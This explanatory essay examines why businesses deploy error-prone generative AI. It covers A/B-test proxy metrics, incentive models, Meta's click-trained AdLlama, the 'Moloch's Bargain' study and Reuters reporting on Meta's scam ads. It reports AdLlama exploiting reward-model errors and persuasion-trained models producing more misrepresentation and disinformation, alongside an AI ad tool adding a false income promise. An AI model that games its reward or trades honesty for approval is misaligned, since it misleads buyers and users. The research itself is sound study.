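# How measured performance gains lead businesses to deploy error-prone generative AI

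## How a firm weighs a measured gain against the cost of errors

Generative AI systems produce text, images, computer code or actions, whereas older machine-learning systems mostly produced a score or a label. Some work as agents, which carry out a task over many steps and can act on other systems, for example by editing files or sending payments. Businesses use generative systems to answer customers, write advertisements, summarise search results and change software, even though they know the systems make mistakes.

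One hypothesis is that firms deploy error-prone generative AI because they try a system and see a measured gain. The gain is an improvement in a number the firm already tracks, such as clicks, cost per customer contact or time per task. On this account, the harm from errors counts for little in the decision because it comes later, is spread over many people, or falls on someone other than the firm. Alternatively, errors may do little harm where firms use AI, or firms may be copying their competitors without having measured any gain.

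Error rates vary widely between current models, so a business choosing a model is also choosing an error rate, along with a price and a level of ability. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, calculates a "hallucination rate" from the factual questions a model fails to answer correctly. It is the share of those questions on which the model guessed instead of declining to answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) put the rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) gave 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The share of all questions answered wrongly is lower, because the hallucination rate leaves out those the model got right. A model that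 answers 70% of questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest is wrong on about 18% of all questions, compared with about 1% if it guesses on 4% of the rest.

### The decision to release

Online firms usually settle such questions with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares the results. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be chance must come from the change itself. Before the test starts, the team chooses an overall evaluation criterion. *Introduction and Motivation*, a chapter in a Cambridge University Press textbook on experiments, defines this as "a quantitative measure of the experiment's objective" and gives active days per user as an example. The criterion is nearly always a proxy metric, an easily measured number that stands in for what the firm really wants, such as customers who stay for years.

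Careful firms check several metrics before releasing a change. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) describes the rule used at Spotify, the music-streaming company, which sorts metrics by role. A success metric is one the change should improve. A guardrail metric must pass a non-inferiority test, which requires evidence that it has not worsened by more than a tolerated margin. A deterioration metric only has to show no statistically significant decline. The rule allows a release only if every guardrail passes and no metric of these three types is significantly worse.

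When a team has too little data on errors, the choice between a guardrail and a deterioration test can decide whether a change ships. A guardrail blocks the change because the team cannot show that the metric has stayed within its margin. A deterioration test blocks the change only if it finds a significant fall in the metric, and with so little data it usually will not find one. Neither test covers costs for which the firm has no metric.

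### Counted cost, firm's cost and external cost

In a hypothetical example, a firm moves part of its help desk to a chatbot. The chatbot handles 1,000,000 contacts and saves $0.50 on each, a measured gain of $500,000. It also makes 30,000 more errors than the human staff would have made. Each error causes $40 of harm, for example when a customer misses a refund deadline or orders a part that does not fit, for a total of $1.2 million.

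Only some of that harm shows up in the figures managers use to make the decision. This counted cost is a tenth of the total here, or $120,000. The firm's cost is everything the firm ends up bearing, counted or not. Here it is half the total, or $600,000, and it includes complaints that other departments deal with and customers who leave the following year. The external cost is the other $600,000, which falls on customers or other people.

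| Point of view | Saving | Cost of errors included | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures used for the decision | $500,000 | $120,000 | gain of $380,000 |
| The firm, eventually | $500,000 | $600,000 | loss of $100,000 |
| Everyone together | $500,000 | $1,200,000 | loss of $700,000 |

In the table, managers expect to gain $380,000 but instead lose $100,000 because of costs the firm does not see. Better measurement would fix this, since a firm that knew it would lose money would not launch. It would not address the further $600,000 in costs, which the firm does not bear.

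A small change to the numbers separates the two failures. Suppose the chatbot makes 20,000 extra errors instead of 30,000. The harm is now $800,000, of which the firm bears $400,000. A firm with perfect information still launches the chatbot because it earns $100,000, even though everyone together, including the firm, loses $300,000. Since the firm has overlooked nothing, only a change in who pays, for instance through liability, would alter its decision.

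Let s be the saving per contact, e the extra error rate, h the harm per error and k the share of the harm that the firm counts. The launch looks worthwhile when s is greater than k × e × h, which means when e is below s/(kh). That limit is 12.5% when k is the tenth that the firm counts, 2.5% when k is the half that it bears, and 1.25% when k includes all of the harm. Going by its own figures, the firm would therefore approve a chatbot with up to ten times the extra error rate at which the deployment stops being worthwhile overall.

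The example is biased against the chatbot. It assumes that the chatbot makes more errors than the staff, though a good system could make fewer. It also leaves out the benefit to customers of quicker answers. A real calculation would have to account for both, and either could reverse the sign of the bottom row.

### Why tests pick up frequent outcomes first

A firm can track a harm and still fail to see it change. A common rule of thumb gives the number of observations that each of the two groups in an A/B test needs:

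n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/δ²

Here p is the rate at which the outcome normally happens and δ is the difference the team wants to detect. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² rounded up, which corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

If an item's click-through rate (clicks divided by the number of times it was shown) is 3%, a 5% relative change is a difference of 0.15 percentage points, and detecting it takes about 207,000 observations per group. If a harm occurs in 1 case in 10,000, detecting a 5% relative change in its rate takes about 64 million observations per group, and detecting a 10% change takes about 16 million.

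If the difference is written as a fraction f of the normal rate, so that δ = fp, the rule becomes n ≈ 16(1 − p)/(pf²). For rare events, halving p therefore roughly doubles the number of observations required. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Variance and significance in large-scale online services* (2016) gives a form that covers any outcome, including amounts of money: n > K·c²/f², where K depends on the tolerated risks of error and c is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For a yes-or-no outcome, c² equals (1 − p)/p, which is about 32 for the clicks and 9,999 for the harm. The blog's term for observations with a large c is "information-poor". Variation in the size of the losses raises c further. If the standard deviation of the losses is twice their average, the 16 million observations become roughly 80 million.

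This argument has limits, because large increases are much easier to detect than small ones. A tenfold rise in the same harm, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, would show up with about 11,000 observations per group. Rarity also cannot explain the chatbot example. If staff get 2% of contacts wrong and the chatbot gets 5% wrong, about 600 contacts per group are enough to reveal the difference, provided that somebody checks whether each answer was correct. Logging a click is free, but verification, meaning a check by a person or another reliable method, costs money every time. How much verification a firm buys depends on how much of the loss it expects to bear.

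A short test also misses delayed effects, however many people take part. For example, a two-week test cannot detect a customer leaving after eight months. To measure these effects, a firm needs a long-run holdout, a randomly chosen group that stays on the old version for months or years.

### Paying people for the part that can be measured

A team within the firm runs the test, and its bonuses and promotions may depend on the result. The analysis so far has left out these incentives by treating the firm as a single decision maker. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides effort between a task the employer can measure and one it cannot. Its example is a teacher whose pay depends on students' scores on tests of basic skills. The teacher might neglect curiosity and creative thinking to teach what is on the tests.

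In the model the worker puts effort t₁ into the measured task and t₂ into the unmeasured one. The employer observes only x = t₁ + ε, where ε is random noise with variance σ², and pays a fixed wage plus α for each unit of x. The two efforts bring the employer a benefit B(t₁, t₂) and cost the worker C(t₁, t₂). Subscripts stand for marginal effects: B₁ is the benefit of slightly more t₁, and C₁₂ is the amount by which slightly more t₁ raises the marginal cost of t₂. The letter r stands for the worker's aversion to risk. If the worker does some of both tasks, the best bonus rate is

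α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

Nobody pays the worker for t₂, so the worker supplies it only up to the point where a little more would start to be a burden. When effort on the measured task rises by one unit, t₂ falls by C₁₂/C₂₂ units, and the employer loses B₂ for each of them. The numerator is therefore the value of one more unit of measured effort minus the value of the t₂ it displaces. A bonus based on a noisy number also exposes the worker to luck, and the denominator reflects the compensation the employer has to pay for that risk.

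The effect can be strong. Suppose that B₁, C₁₁ and C₂₂ are 1, C₁₂ is 0.5, and the employer measures the first task perfectly, so that σ² is zero. The best bonus rate is then α = 1 − 0.5B₂. This rate is 1 if the unmeasured task is worthless, 0.5 if it is worth as much as the measured task, and zero if it is worth twice as much. Measuring the first task more precisely would not raise the rate, because the example already assumes no measurement error.

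Holmstrom and Milgrom also proved that the best contract for a building contractor can be a fixed sum with no bonus for speed, even if the contractor does not mind risk. In their model, the owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not whether the contractor is careful, and the job is worth nothing without any care. The contractor can shift effort freely between speed and care, so any bonus for speed draws all the effort to speed.

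Extending the argument from contractors to AI deployment requires a small inference. The firm measures cost per contact but not care over errors. A team with a large bonus for savings would give less attention to errors even if its members were honest and the savings were real. Besides weaker bonuses, the paper offers two remedies. An employer can give the hard-to-measure work to different people, such as error checkers whose pay does not depend on the launch, or it can restrict what workers may do instead of trying to reward them correctly.

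The argument depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the worker is willing to do some of the unmeasured task without extra pay. Otherwise, a worker on a fixed wage would take no care at all. The second is that the employer knows roughly what the unmeasured task is worth. An employer who knows this and still pays heavily for clicks may have decided that errors do not matter much, so strong incentives on a proxy metric are not by themselves evidence of a mistake.

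### Repeat customers and reputation

The main objection to this account is that customers notice poor quality and leave. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked when the threat of losing customers is enough to keep a seller honest without help from the courts. In their model, buyers cannot judge quality before they buy. They find out afterwards, tell every other buyer at no cost, and never return to a seller who cheated.

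Suppose a seller can earn a profit of H every period by producing honestly, or earn D once and nothing afterwards by selling poor goods at the high price. At an interest rate of i per period, honesty is worth H/i today and cheating is worth D/(1 + i). The seller stays honest as long as D/H is less than (1 + i)/i. At 5% interest the limit is 21, so cheating pays only if it earns more than 21 times the normal profit for one period.

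How strong this protection is depends on H. Under perfect competition the price just covers the cost of good quality, so H is zero and the seller always cheats. Klein and Leffler's central result is that customers have to pay a premium above that price, so that the seller has something to lose by cheating. The protection also weakens as the period, the time between one purchase and the next, gets longer. If customers buy only once in ten years, 5% a year compounds to about 63% per period, and the critical ratio falls from 21 to about 2.6.

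Klein and Leffler noted several conditions under which the mechanism weakens or fails. If buyers cannot tell which firm made a product, a bad one damages the whole industry, and the firm that made it bears only a fraction of the loss. If buyers share information poorly, forget, or are constantly joined by uninformed newcomers, cheating is more profitable and the premium has to be higher. If everyone knows when the firm's last period will be, no premium is high enough to prevent cheating. Their assumptions imply two more limits. Buyers have to discover the poor quality eventually, and a customer who believes a chatbot's wrong answer about a refund may never do so. The punishment also consists of lost purchases, so people who are harmed but aren't customers cannot impose it.

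Even where reputation works well, it affects the cost the firm bears but not the cost its managers count. In the chatbot example, the firm's $600,000 cost includes the business it loses when customers leave next year, which the managers' $120,000 figure omits. Such a firm would launch, lose money and later change course, unless its managers foresaw the loss.

### What firms say about adopting and delaying

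In *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain*, an article for the World Economic Forum, Apotheker (2026), a managing director at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), reported that 60% of chief executives had "intentionally slowed implementation due to concerns over potential errors and malfunctions". The figure comes from BCG's annual survey, AI Radar, and appears in a passage about AI agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for an AI insurance market, cites the article for the statement that some 60% of business leaders have slowed down, but the respondents were chief executives, mostly of companies with revenue above $500 million. The survey's slide deck, *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (BCG, 2026), lists 640 chief executives among 2,360 respondents but omits the question about slowing down. Without the question's wording, readers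 cannot tell whether those who reported slowing down had delayed a project by a month or cancelled it.

A survey of 775 business leaders by AvePoint, a software vendor, produced a larger number. Apostol (2025) reported in *AI Progress Hits Pause* that 85.7% of organisations had slowed their introduction of AI. Inaccurate output was the leading reason, at 68.7%, just ahead of data security at 68.5%. AvePoint has an interest in such findings, and the figures are more than a year old. Still, both surveys are evidence against the idea that firms are unaware of errors in general.

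Firms seem to worry more about paying for errors than about the errors themselves. *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) describes banks that were holding back because they might be responsible if an agent used a customer's account to buy something the customer did not want. Rob Hornby, joint head of the consulting firm AlixPartners, told Peck that companies stop an activity as soon as they think they might be liable for it. This is one consultant's impression, but it is what we would expect if firms give more weight to their own costs than to external costs.

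Firms have slowed down without cutting their spending on AI. In BCG's survey, 94% of respondents said their organisation would keep investing even if AI did not pay off in 2026. About 90% of the chief executives surveyed expected AI agents to deliver a measurable return that year.

### Two rival explanations

Firms may be putting AI where mistakes do little damage. If each error in the chatbot example did $10 of harm instead of $40, the total harm would be $300,000 and the launch would produce a net gain of $200,000 across everyone affected, so the decision to launch would not be puzzling. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (Hasan, Oettl and Samila, 2025) argues on theoretical grounds that general-purpose models suit broad, low-risk tasks, while specialised systems suit high-stakes work.

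Survey evidence is consistent with this. In December 2024, the insurance broker Gallagher asked businesses what they used AI for, and the most common answers were handling customer inquiries (36%), summarising documents (35%) and writing emails (32%), according to Risk & Insurance's *Business AI Adoption Shifts Toward Risk-Aware Approach* (2025). The same respondents' top concern was AI errors. A year later, *Business leaders still don't trust AI agents, Harvard survey shows* (Kulp, 2025) reported on a survey by the software company Workato and Harvard Business Review, which found that agents were not in charge of core business functions.

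These surveys cannot show who is harmed by the errors. A mistake in an internal summary mostly wastes the firm's own time. Mistakes most easily affect people outside the firm when the AI handles customer inquiries, the most common use on Gallagher's list. A manager could sincerely call such an application low-risk and mean only that the firm itself has little to lose.

The other rival explanation is that many firms never had a measured gain to weigh. PwC (2026) reported uneven returns from AI in its survey of chief executives. According to BriefGlance's *CEO Confidence Hits 5-Year Low* (2026), 56% saw no significant financial benefit and 12% saw both lower costs and higher revenue. Peck heard of a manager who inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what the money had bought.

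Pressure from rivals and boards could also lead firms to deploy AI without a measured gain. When BCG asked chief executives how they felt about investing in AI, 26% in the United Kingdom and 23% in the United States chose "pressured to act or risk falling behind", against 8% in Greater China and 3% in India. Half of all respondents believed that their own job depended on getting AI right. In a separate BCG survey in March 2026, *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory* (2026), 61% of chief executives agreed that their board was rushing the change. In every region of the first survey, however, confidence that AI would pay off was a far more common answer than pressure, although such confidence is an expectation rather than a measured gain.

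Firms sometimes measure adoption itself rather than its results. In *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons* (Lazzaro, 2026), Kim Basile, chief information officer of the technology services company Kyndryl, says that in its first year the company was "all about counting agents", but the count turned out to be of little use for understanding the business. An agent count is a proxy metric that rises with every deployment, whether the deployment is good or bad.

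More recent evidence again suggests that the gains are real, at least locally. *CEOs are starting to see value from AI. Now comes execution* (IADS, 2026) summarises a July 2026 BCG survey in which nearly nine in ten chief executives reported lower costs or higher revenue from AI in targeted areas, though most struggled to turn this into results for the whole company. A help desk can cut its cost per contact with little effect on the company's accounts, so the two findings are compatible, and the measurement hypothesis requires only a local gain of this kind. A firm may also adopt AI because of pressure and use measured gains to choose where to deploy it.

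The mining company Freeport-McMoRan fits neither rival explanation very well, because the stakes were not small and the firm did measure. Its managers told Lazzaro that they set a specific target for each process they hand to agents. Over six months, the company ran about $500 million of complicated sales invoices for one product line through agents. It reported significant savings and now plans to extend the method to other products. But either the company or a commercial customer has good reason to catch a wrong invoice, so the firm is likely to count much more of the cost of such errors than the tenth counted in the chatbot example.

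## Advertising text trained to earn clicks

A false claim in an advertisement can benefit the firm that makes it, unlike a wrong invoice. The claim may bring in more clicks, which the advertiser and the platform both track, while the harm falls on a buyer who finds out later or never does. If measured gains lead firms to accept errors, advertising is one of the more likely places for this to happen.

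Meta trained a language model on click-through rates and tested it with real advertisers and users, but did not report whether the model's ad text was accurate. Two Stanford University researchers checked accuracy after similar training, but they used simulated customers.

### How Meta trained AdLlama

In November 2023, Meta launched Text Generation, a feature that uses a large language model to suggest other wordings for an advertiser's text. The advertiser can edit the suggestions, choose among them or ignore them, and can run up to five versions of the ad. Meta's delivery system then favours the versions that perform best.

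The first models behind the feature learned by imitating rewritten ads. Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter version of its Llama 2 Chat model, which is small by current standards, on pairs of original ads and improved rewrites. A larger Llama 2 model wrote all the rewrites for the first imitation model, and Meta added rewrites by human contractors for the second. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta turned the second model into AdLlama by training it on clicks.

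The team started with records from an older tool that lets advertisers write several texts for the same ad. The image, title and target audience stay the same, so the text is the likely cause of any real difference in click-through rate. The team formed about 7 million pairs from English texts that Facebook had shown at least 2,000 times each, and marked the text with the higher click-through rate in each pair as the winner. Some of these labels must be wrong, because 2,000 views at a click-through rate of 3% produce about 60 clicks, and chance alone typically moves that number by about 8 in either direction.

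Next, the team trained a reward model, which gives a score r(x, y) to an ad text y written in response to a prompt x. The scores translate into the probability that one text beats another:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))])

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a one-point lead raises a text's chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded winners as probable as possible. The finished reward model picked the winner in about 57% of pairs it had not seen, only a little better than guessing. Even a weak signal can improve the average ad if the training applies it many times.

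The last step was reinforcement learning. The language model writes ads, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring text more likely. The aim is to find the model π that maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL[π(·|x), π_ref(·|x)] − α · length(y)

over prompts x from a collection of past ads and the texts y that the model writes for them. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's choice of words has drifted from that of a reference model, normally the same model before this stage of training. The last term counts the tokens (words or parts of words) in the text, because the model otherwise tended to write ads that were too long. The weights β and α set how heavily each penalty counts.

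Even with both penalties, long training could make the ads repetitive or irrelevant while their reward scores kept rising, probably because the model had begun to exploit mistakes in the reward model. The team therefore used a second reward model and a small number of human ratings to choose among saved versions of AdLlama. People can spot a repetitive ad just by reading it, but they need to know the product to spot a false one.

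The objective does not directly reward accuracy. The drift penalty gives some indirect protection because it keeps AdLlama close to a model that had learned to reword ads. But the reward model learned from ads that people wrote to sell things, and if exaggeration earned those ads more clicks, the model would have learned to favour it. Jiang and colleagues do not report a test of this.

### The gain in clicks

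Meta ran an A/B test on 34,849 advertisers in the United States from 16 February to 25 April 2024. It gave AdLlama to 17,217 of them and the second imitation model to the other 17,632. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations in total. Both groups had an AI tool, so the test measures the value of training on clicks but not whether AI writes better ads than people do.

Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate after adjustment for differences such as budget and past performance, a rise from about 3.1% to 3.3% (p = 0.0296). The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%, so the true gain might be very small or nearly double the estimate. The average number of variations per advertiser also rose, from 16.8 to 19.9, while the number of ads hardly changed. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions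 better.

Two extra clicks per 1,000 views help a shop only if some of them lead to sales. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks are a proxy for purchases, and say they used clicks because purchases are sparse and therefore noisier. In a hypothetical example, an ad with a million views gets 31,000 clicks, and 2% of the people who click buy the product, for 620 sales. A 6.7% gain raises clicks to about 33,100. If the new text attracts people who are misinformed or less interested, and the share who buy drops below about 1.87%, the advertiser sells less than before. The click-through rate would not show this loss, and at these rates a test that measured sales would need about 50 times as many views as a test that measured clicks to detect the same relative change.

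Neither the paper nor its supplement reports whether the ads were truthful. Hallucination, meaning content that a model makes up, comes up once, in a passage on the training data for the imitation models. Jiang and colleagues write that the AI-written rewrites were more creative than the human ones but had "higher hallucination rates", and that the second imitation model learned from a mixture of the two. So the team knew about the problem and took a step that should have reduced it. The published test results don't show whether training on clicks then raised or lowered the hallucination rate.

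Advertisers provided a check on errors, since an AI-written text could run only if the advertiser selected it, and a shop owner knows better than Meta whether the shop offers free delivery. This makes AdLlama weaker evidence of careless deployment than it first appears. The check works best against errors that would cost the advertiser money, such as a nonexistent discount, and less well against flattering exaggerations that bring in customers, because the advertiser also profits from those.

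### Deception in simulated markets

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training a model to win over an audience makes its text less honest. The title refers to competitive success that sacrifices honesty or safety. They trained two openly available models with about 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on three tasks: writing sales pitches from Amazon's descriptions of electronics, campaign statements from the biographies of candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to be persuasive while staying faithful to the source. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for evaluation.

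The audience consisted of 20 characters played by another model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. For each character, GPT-4o mini read two competing texts, wrote out a reaction and chose one of the texts. El and Zou then used these choices in two ways:

- Rejection fine-tuning keeps the text that most of the audience preferred, discards the other, and trains the model to produce more text like the one it kept.
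- Text feedback does the same but also trains the model to predict the written reactions of all 20 characters, so that it can learn which parts of a pitch they liked.

Unlike Meta's objective, neither method includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model.

A third model, GPT-4o, checked the sales pitches for misrepresentation, meaning unfair or deceptive practices. It checked the campaign statements and social media posts for disinformation, which El and Zou defined as figures that do not appear in the source. It also checked the campaign statements for populist language and the posts for encouragement of unsafe or illegal acts. The table gives the results for text feedback.

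| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | Share of texts with each problem, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | misrepresentation 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | misrepresentation 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | disinformation 5.08% → 6.41%; populism 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | disinformation 5.70% → 7.23%; populism 26.69% → 29.87% |
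| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | disinformation 7.78% → 5.53%; unsafe encouragement 0.98% → 1.37% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | disinformation 1.66% → 4.79%; unsafe encouragement 1.60% → 1.86% |

In their abstract, El and Zou report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure reflects a trained Llama model winning 56.3% of its contests with the untrained one, where equal models would each win 50%. Every simulated customer had to buy one of the two products, so total sales could not rise. The deception figure is a relative increase, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%. The two figures come from different training methods. Rejection fine-tuning produced the 6.3% gain and raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%, while text feedback produced a 5.9% gain and the 14.0% rise.

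The election figures in the abstract come from two models trained with different methods. Llama with text feedback gained 4.9% in vote share. The rises of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populist language reported alongside that gain come from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4% in vote share. The social media figures all come from one model, Qwen with text feedback, which gained 7.5% in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more unsafe encouragement. The abstract listed for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, where El and Zou present the work, pairs the figures the same way.

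The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing rests on very few pitches. El and Zou had GPT-4o judge the pitches three times and averaged the results. In both the second and third runs, it flagged 26 of Llama's 1,024 pitches before training and 26 after. The whole increase comes from the first run, in which it flagged 18 before training and 28 after. The count before training varied by 8 pitches between runs, more than the average increase of about 3.

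Other comparisons are more convincing. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city. In this version, Llama with text feedback won 57.1% of the sales contests, and GPT-4o flagged 33, 36 and 41 pitches in its three runs, compared with 22, 24 and 29 before training. Average misrepresentation rose in all eight sales comparisons across both models, both methods and both audiences. Some of the increases were tiny, but chance alone would not easily explain eight increases out of eight.

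The other harms were less consistent. With the second audience, disinformation in campaign statements did not rise on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. Llama's social media posts became more popular after training, yet contained less disinformation in every version of the experiment. Qwen's sales pitches to the first audience became more deceptive but hardly sold better. Approval and falsehood evidently do not always increase together.

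### How far simulated buyers resemble real ones

The measures of dishonesty are rough. For sales, El and Zou asked GPT-4o whether a pitch recommended, justified or minimised conduct that would probably count as unfair or deceptive. This differs slightly from asking whether the pitch's claims match the product description. Human labels agreed with GPT-4o's on 18 of the 20 sales pitches that El and Zou checked. The disinformation test caught a post that raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80. But as worded, it would also flag a correct figure that the model had added from general knowledge, and it would miss a false claim that contained no number.

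Some of the simulated buyers were film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, but the larger problem is that none of them received the product. They could not return a watch case that turned out not to be silicone, write an angry review, or avoid the seller next time. Customers punish dishonest sellers in these ways in Klein and Leffler's model of reputation. El and Zou note that real people can also draw on outside knowledge and penalise made-up claims, which might reduce the effect. Their results are therefore a poor guide to a seller's profit over several years.

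El and Zou's results are a better guide to training on clicks. The click-through rates used to train AdLlama resemble the choices of El and Zou's audience in that people click on an ad before they receive the product, and the click counts even if they are later disappointed. The remaining differences mostly favour AdLlama. Its reward came from real people, its objective penalised drift, and an advertiser had to approve every text.

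A business could easily miss a rise as small as the one in El and Zou's abstract. By the usual rule of thumb for A/B tests, detecting a change from 2.28% to 2.60% takes about 35,000 texts in each group, and somebody has to check every text. Meta's test had roughly 300,000 variations in each group. Meta therefore had more than enough texts to find out whether training on clicks made real ads less truthful, but it would have had to pay to have them checked.

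Suppliers of AI models restrict some uses of this kind. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini on campaign statements through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the job as unsafe, though it accepted the sales and social media tasks.

### Ads that look AI-made

If people distrust AI-generated ads, they might punish careless use of AI by not clicking. Exner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025), from the Technical University of Munich, Columbia Business School and Harvard Business School, studied this in *AI in disguise* with data from Taboola, a company that places ads on news sites. In the summer of 2023, Taboola introduced a free tool that generates images and captions for advertisers. The researchers looked at the images.

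Ads with AI-generated images had a click-through rate of 0.76%, against 0.65% for ads with human-made images, a relative difference of about 17%. But advertisers chose when to use the tool, and they may have used it for products that attract more clicks anyway. Exner and colleagues therefore compared ads from the same advertiser and campaign that started on the same day and led to the same web page, which left 4,633 ads in 1,186 small natural experiments. In this comparison, the estimated effect of AI was slightly negative and not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 19% fewer clicks to 6% more. An advertiser who compared only the overall click-through rates would have seen a gain that AI probably did not cause.

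Exner and colleagues asked people whether the ad images looked AI-made, and people judged more than 45% of the AI-generated ones to be definitely or probably human. AI-generated images earned significantly more clicks than human-made ones only if they did not look like AI. Strong colours made people suspect AI. Large faces and attractive composition made them think a human had made the image, although the AI images had larger faces and scored higher for aesthetics.

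Viewers do seem to penalize ads that look AI-generated, but the penalty has little to do with the ads' accuracy. An advertiser can avoid it by choosing a less garish picture. Image generators have also improved a great deal since 2023, so fewer AI-generated ads are likely to be recognizable now.

The ads were not labelled as AI-made, so the study measured viewers' suspicion of AI rather than their response to disclosure. If a label puts people off in the same way as an artificial look, advertisers would lose clicks by disclosing their use of AI and would have a reason to avoid labels unless the law requires them. This is an inference from unlabelled ads, and a label might also reassure some viewers that the advertiser has nothing to hide.

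### Meta's limits on action against scam ads

AdLlama does not show how Meta would act if it knew that a profitable advertising practice harmed users. Documents about scam ads give some evidence. They concern fraud by advertisers rather than mistakes by AI, but Meta faced a similar choice between earning revenue and preventing harm to other people. Jeff Horwitz of the news agency Reuters described the documents in November 2025, in the first story collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

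According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue. For the first half of 2025, that comes to about $135 million out of $90 billion. The manager in charge wrote that the limit covered honest ads blocked by mistake as well as scams, and added, "We have specific revenue guardrails." Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

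If the documents are right, revenue served as a guardrail metric, as in Spotify's release rule, and could block changes that would reduce fraud.

Meta knew about the harm. Its staff estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, that these ads brought in about $7 billion a year, and that the platforms played a part in a third of all successful scams in the United States. The company also compared the revenue with the penalties it expected. In one document, it anticipated fines of up to $1 billion. In another, it estimated that the scam ads with the greatest legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months, and concluded that this almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators. Better measurement would not change a decision based on this comparison, because people outside the company bear most of the loss.

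Stone said that the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". He called a widely quoted estimate, that 10.1% of Meta's 2024 revenue would come from ads for scams and banned goods, "rough and overly-inclusive". He said the true figure was lower but did not provide it. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025. The documents include plans to reduce the share of revenue from such ads to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027.

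Meta did give up some revenue. It bans an advertiser only when its systems estimate at least a 95% chance of fraud, but in 2024 it began charging suspected fraudsters below that threshold more for each ad. Stone said that tests showed fewer scam reports and a slight fall in advertising revenue. Horwitz and Tham reported in December 2025 that a larger effort, by a special team, had cut the share of Meta's Chinese revenue that came from scams and other banned ads from 19% to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone replied that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

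Meta estimated that verifying the identity of every advertiser in the world would cost about $2 billion, and that blocking unverified advertisers could cost up to 4.8% of revenue. It decided to verify advertisers only where the law required it. Taiwan then required verification and threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's profit there, and Meta complied. In Meta's own tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads by as much as 29% in the places that required it. Meta's delivery system then showed many of the blocked ads to people in other countries, and Meta acknowledged in a document that this would move the harm to those countries.

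### AI ad tools and scams in 2026

Horwitz also found that Meta's AI tools could make a scam more persuasive. In November 2025 he created a test ad that asked viewers whether they wanted to earn 10% a week on their money, an annual return of more than 14,000%. A Meta feature called Advantage+ offered ten AI-generated alternatives, one of which added a promise of "a steady weekly income with our proven system". Meta suggested that he approve all ten so its platform could test them and spend his money on the best performers. He refused because some of the claims were false.

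This is one test by one reporter, who did not identify the model that wrote the text, so nobody can attribute the false claims to training on clicks. The test does show that the advertiser's check can fail when the advertiser is dishonest, because the person best placed to reject a false claim wants it to run. Approving many versions together would also weaken the check for honest advertisers, who may not read them all.

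Meta (2026) reported second-quarter revenue of $60.8 billion, 28% more than a year earlier, and Zuckerberg said that "AI is accelerating our core business today". But costs rose by 55% and operating profit fell by 8%. In the third quarter, revenue rose by 26% to $64.6 billion while capital spending nearly doubled (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). These totals depend on everything that affects Meta's advertising sales, including the systems that decide who sees which ad, so they don't measure how much AI-written text contributed. AdLlama's A/B test remains much better evidence of that, although the model it tested is now more than two years old.

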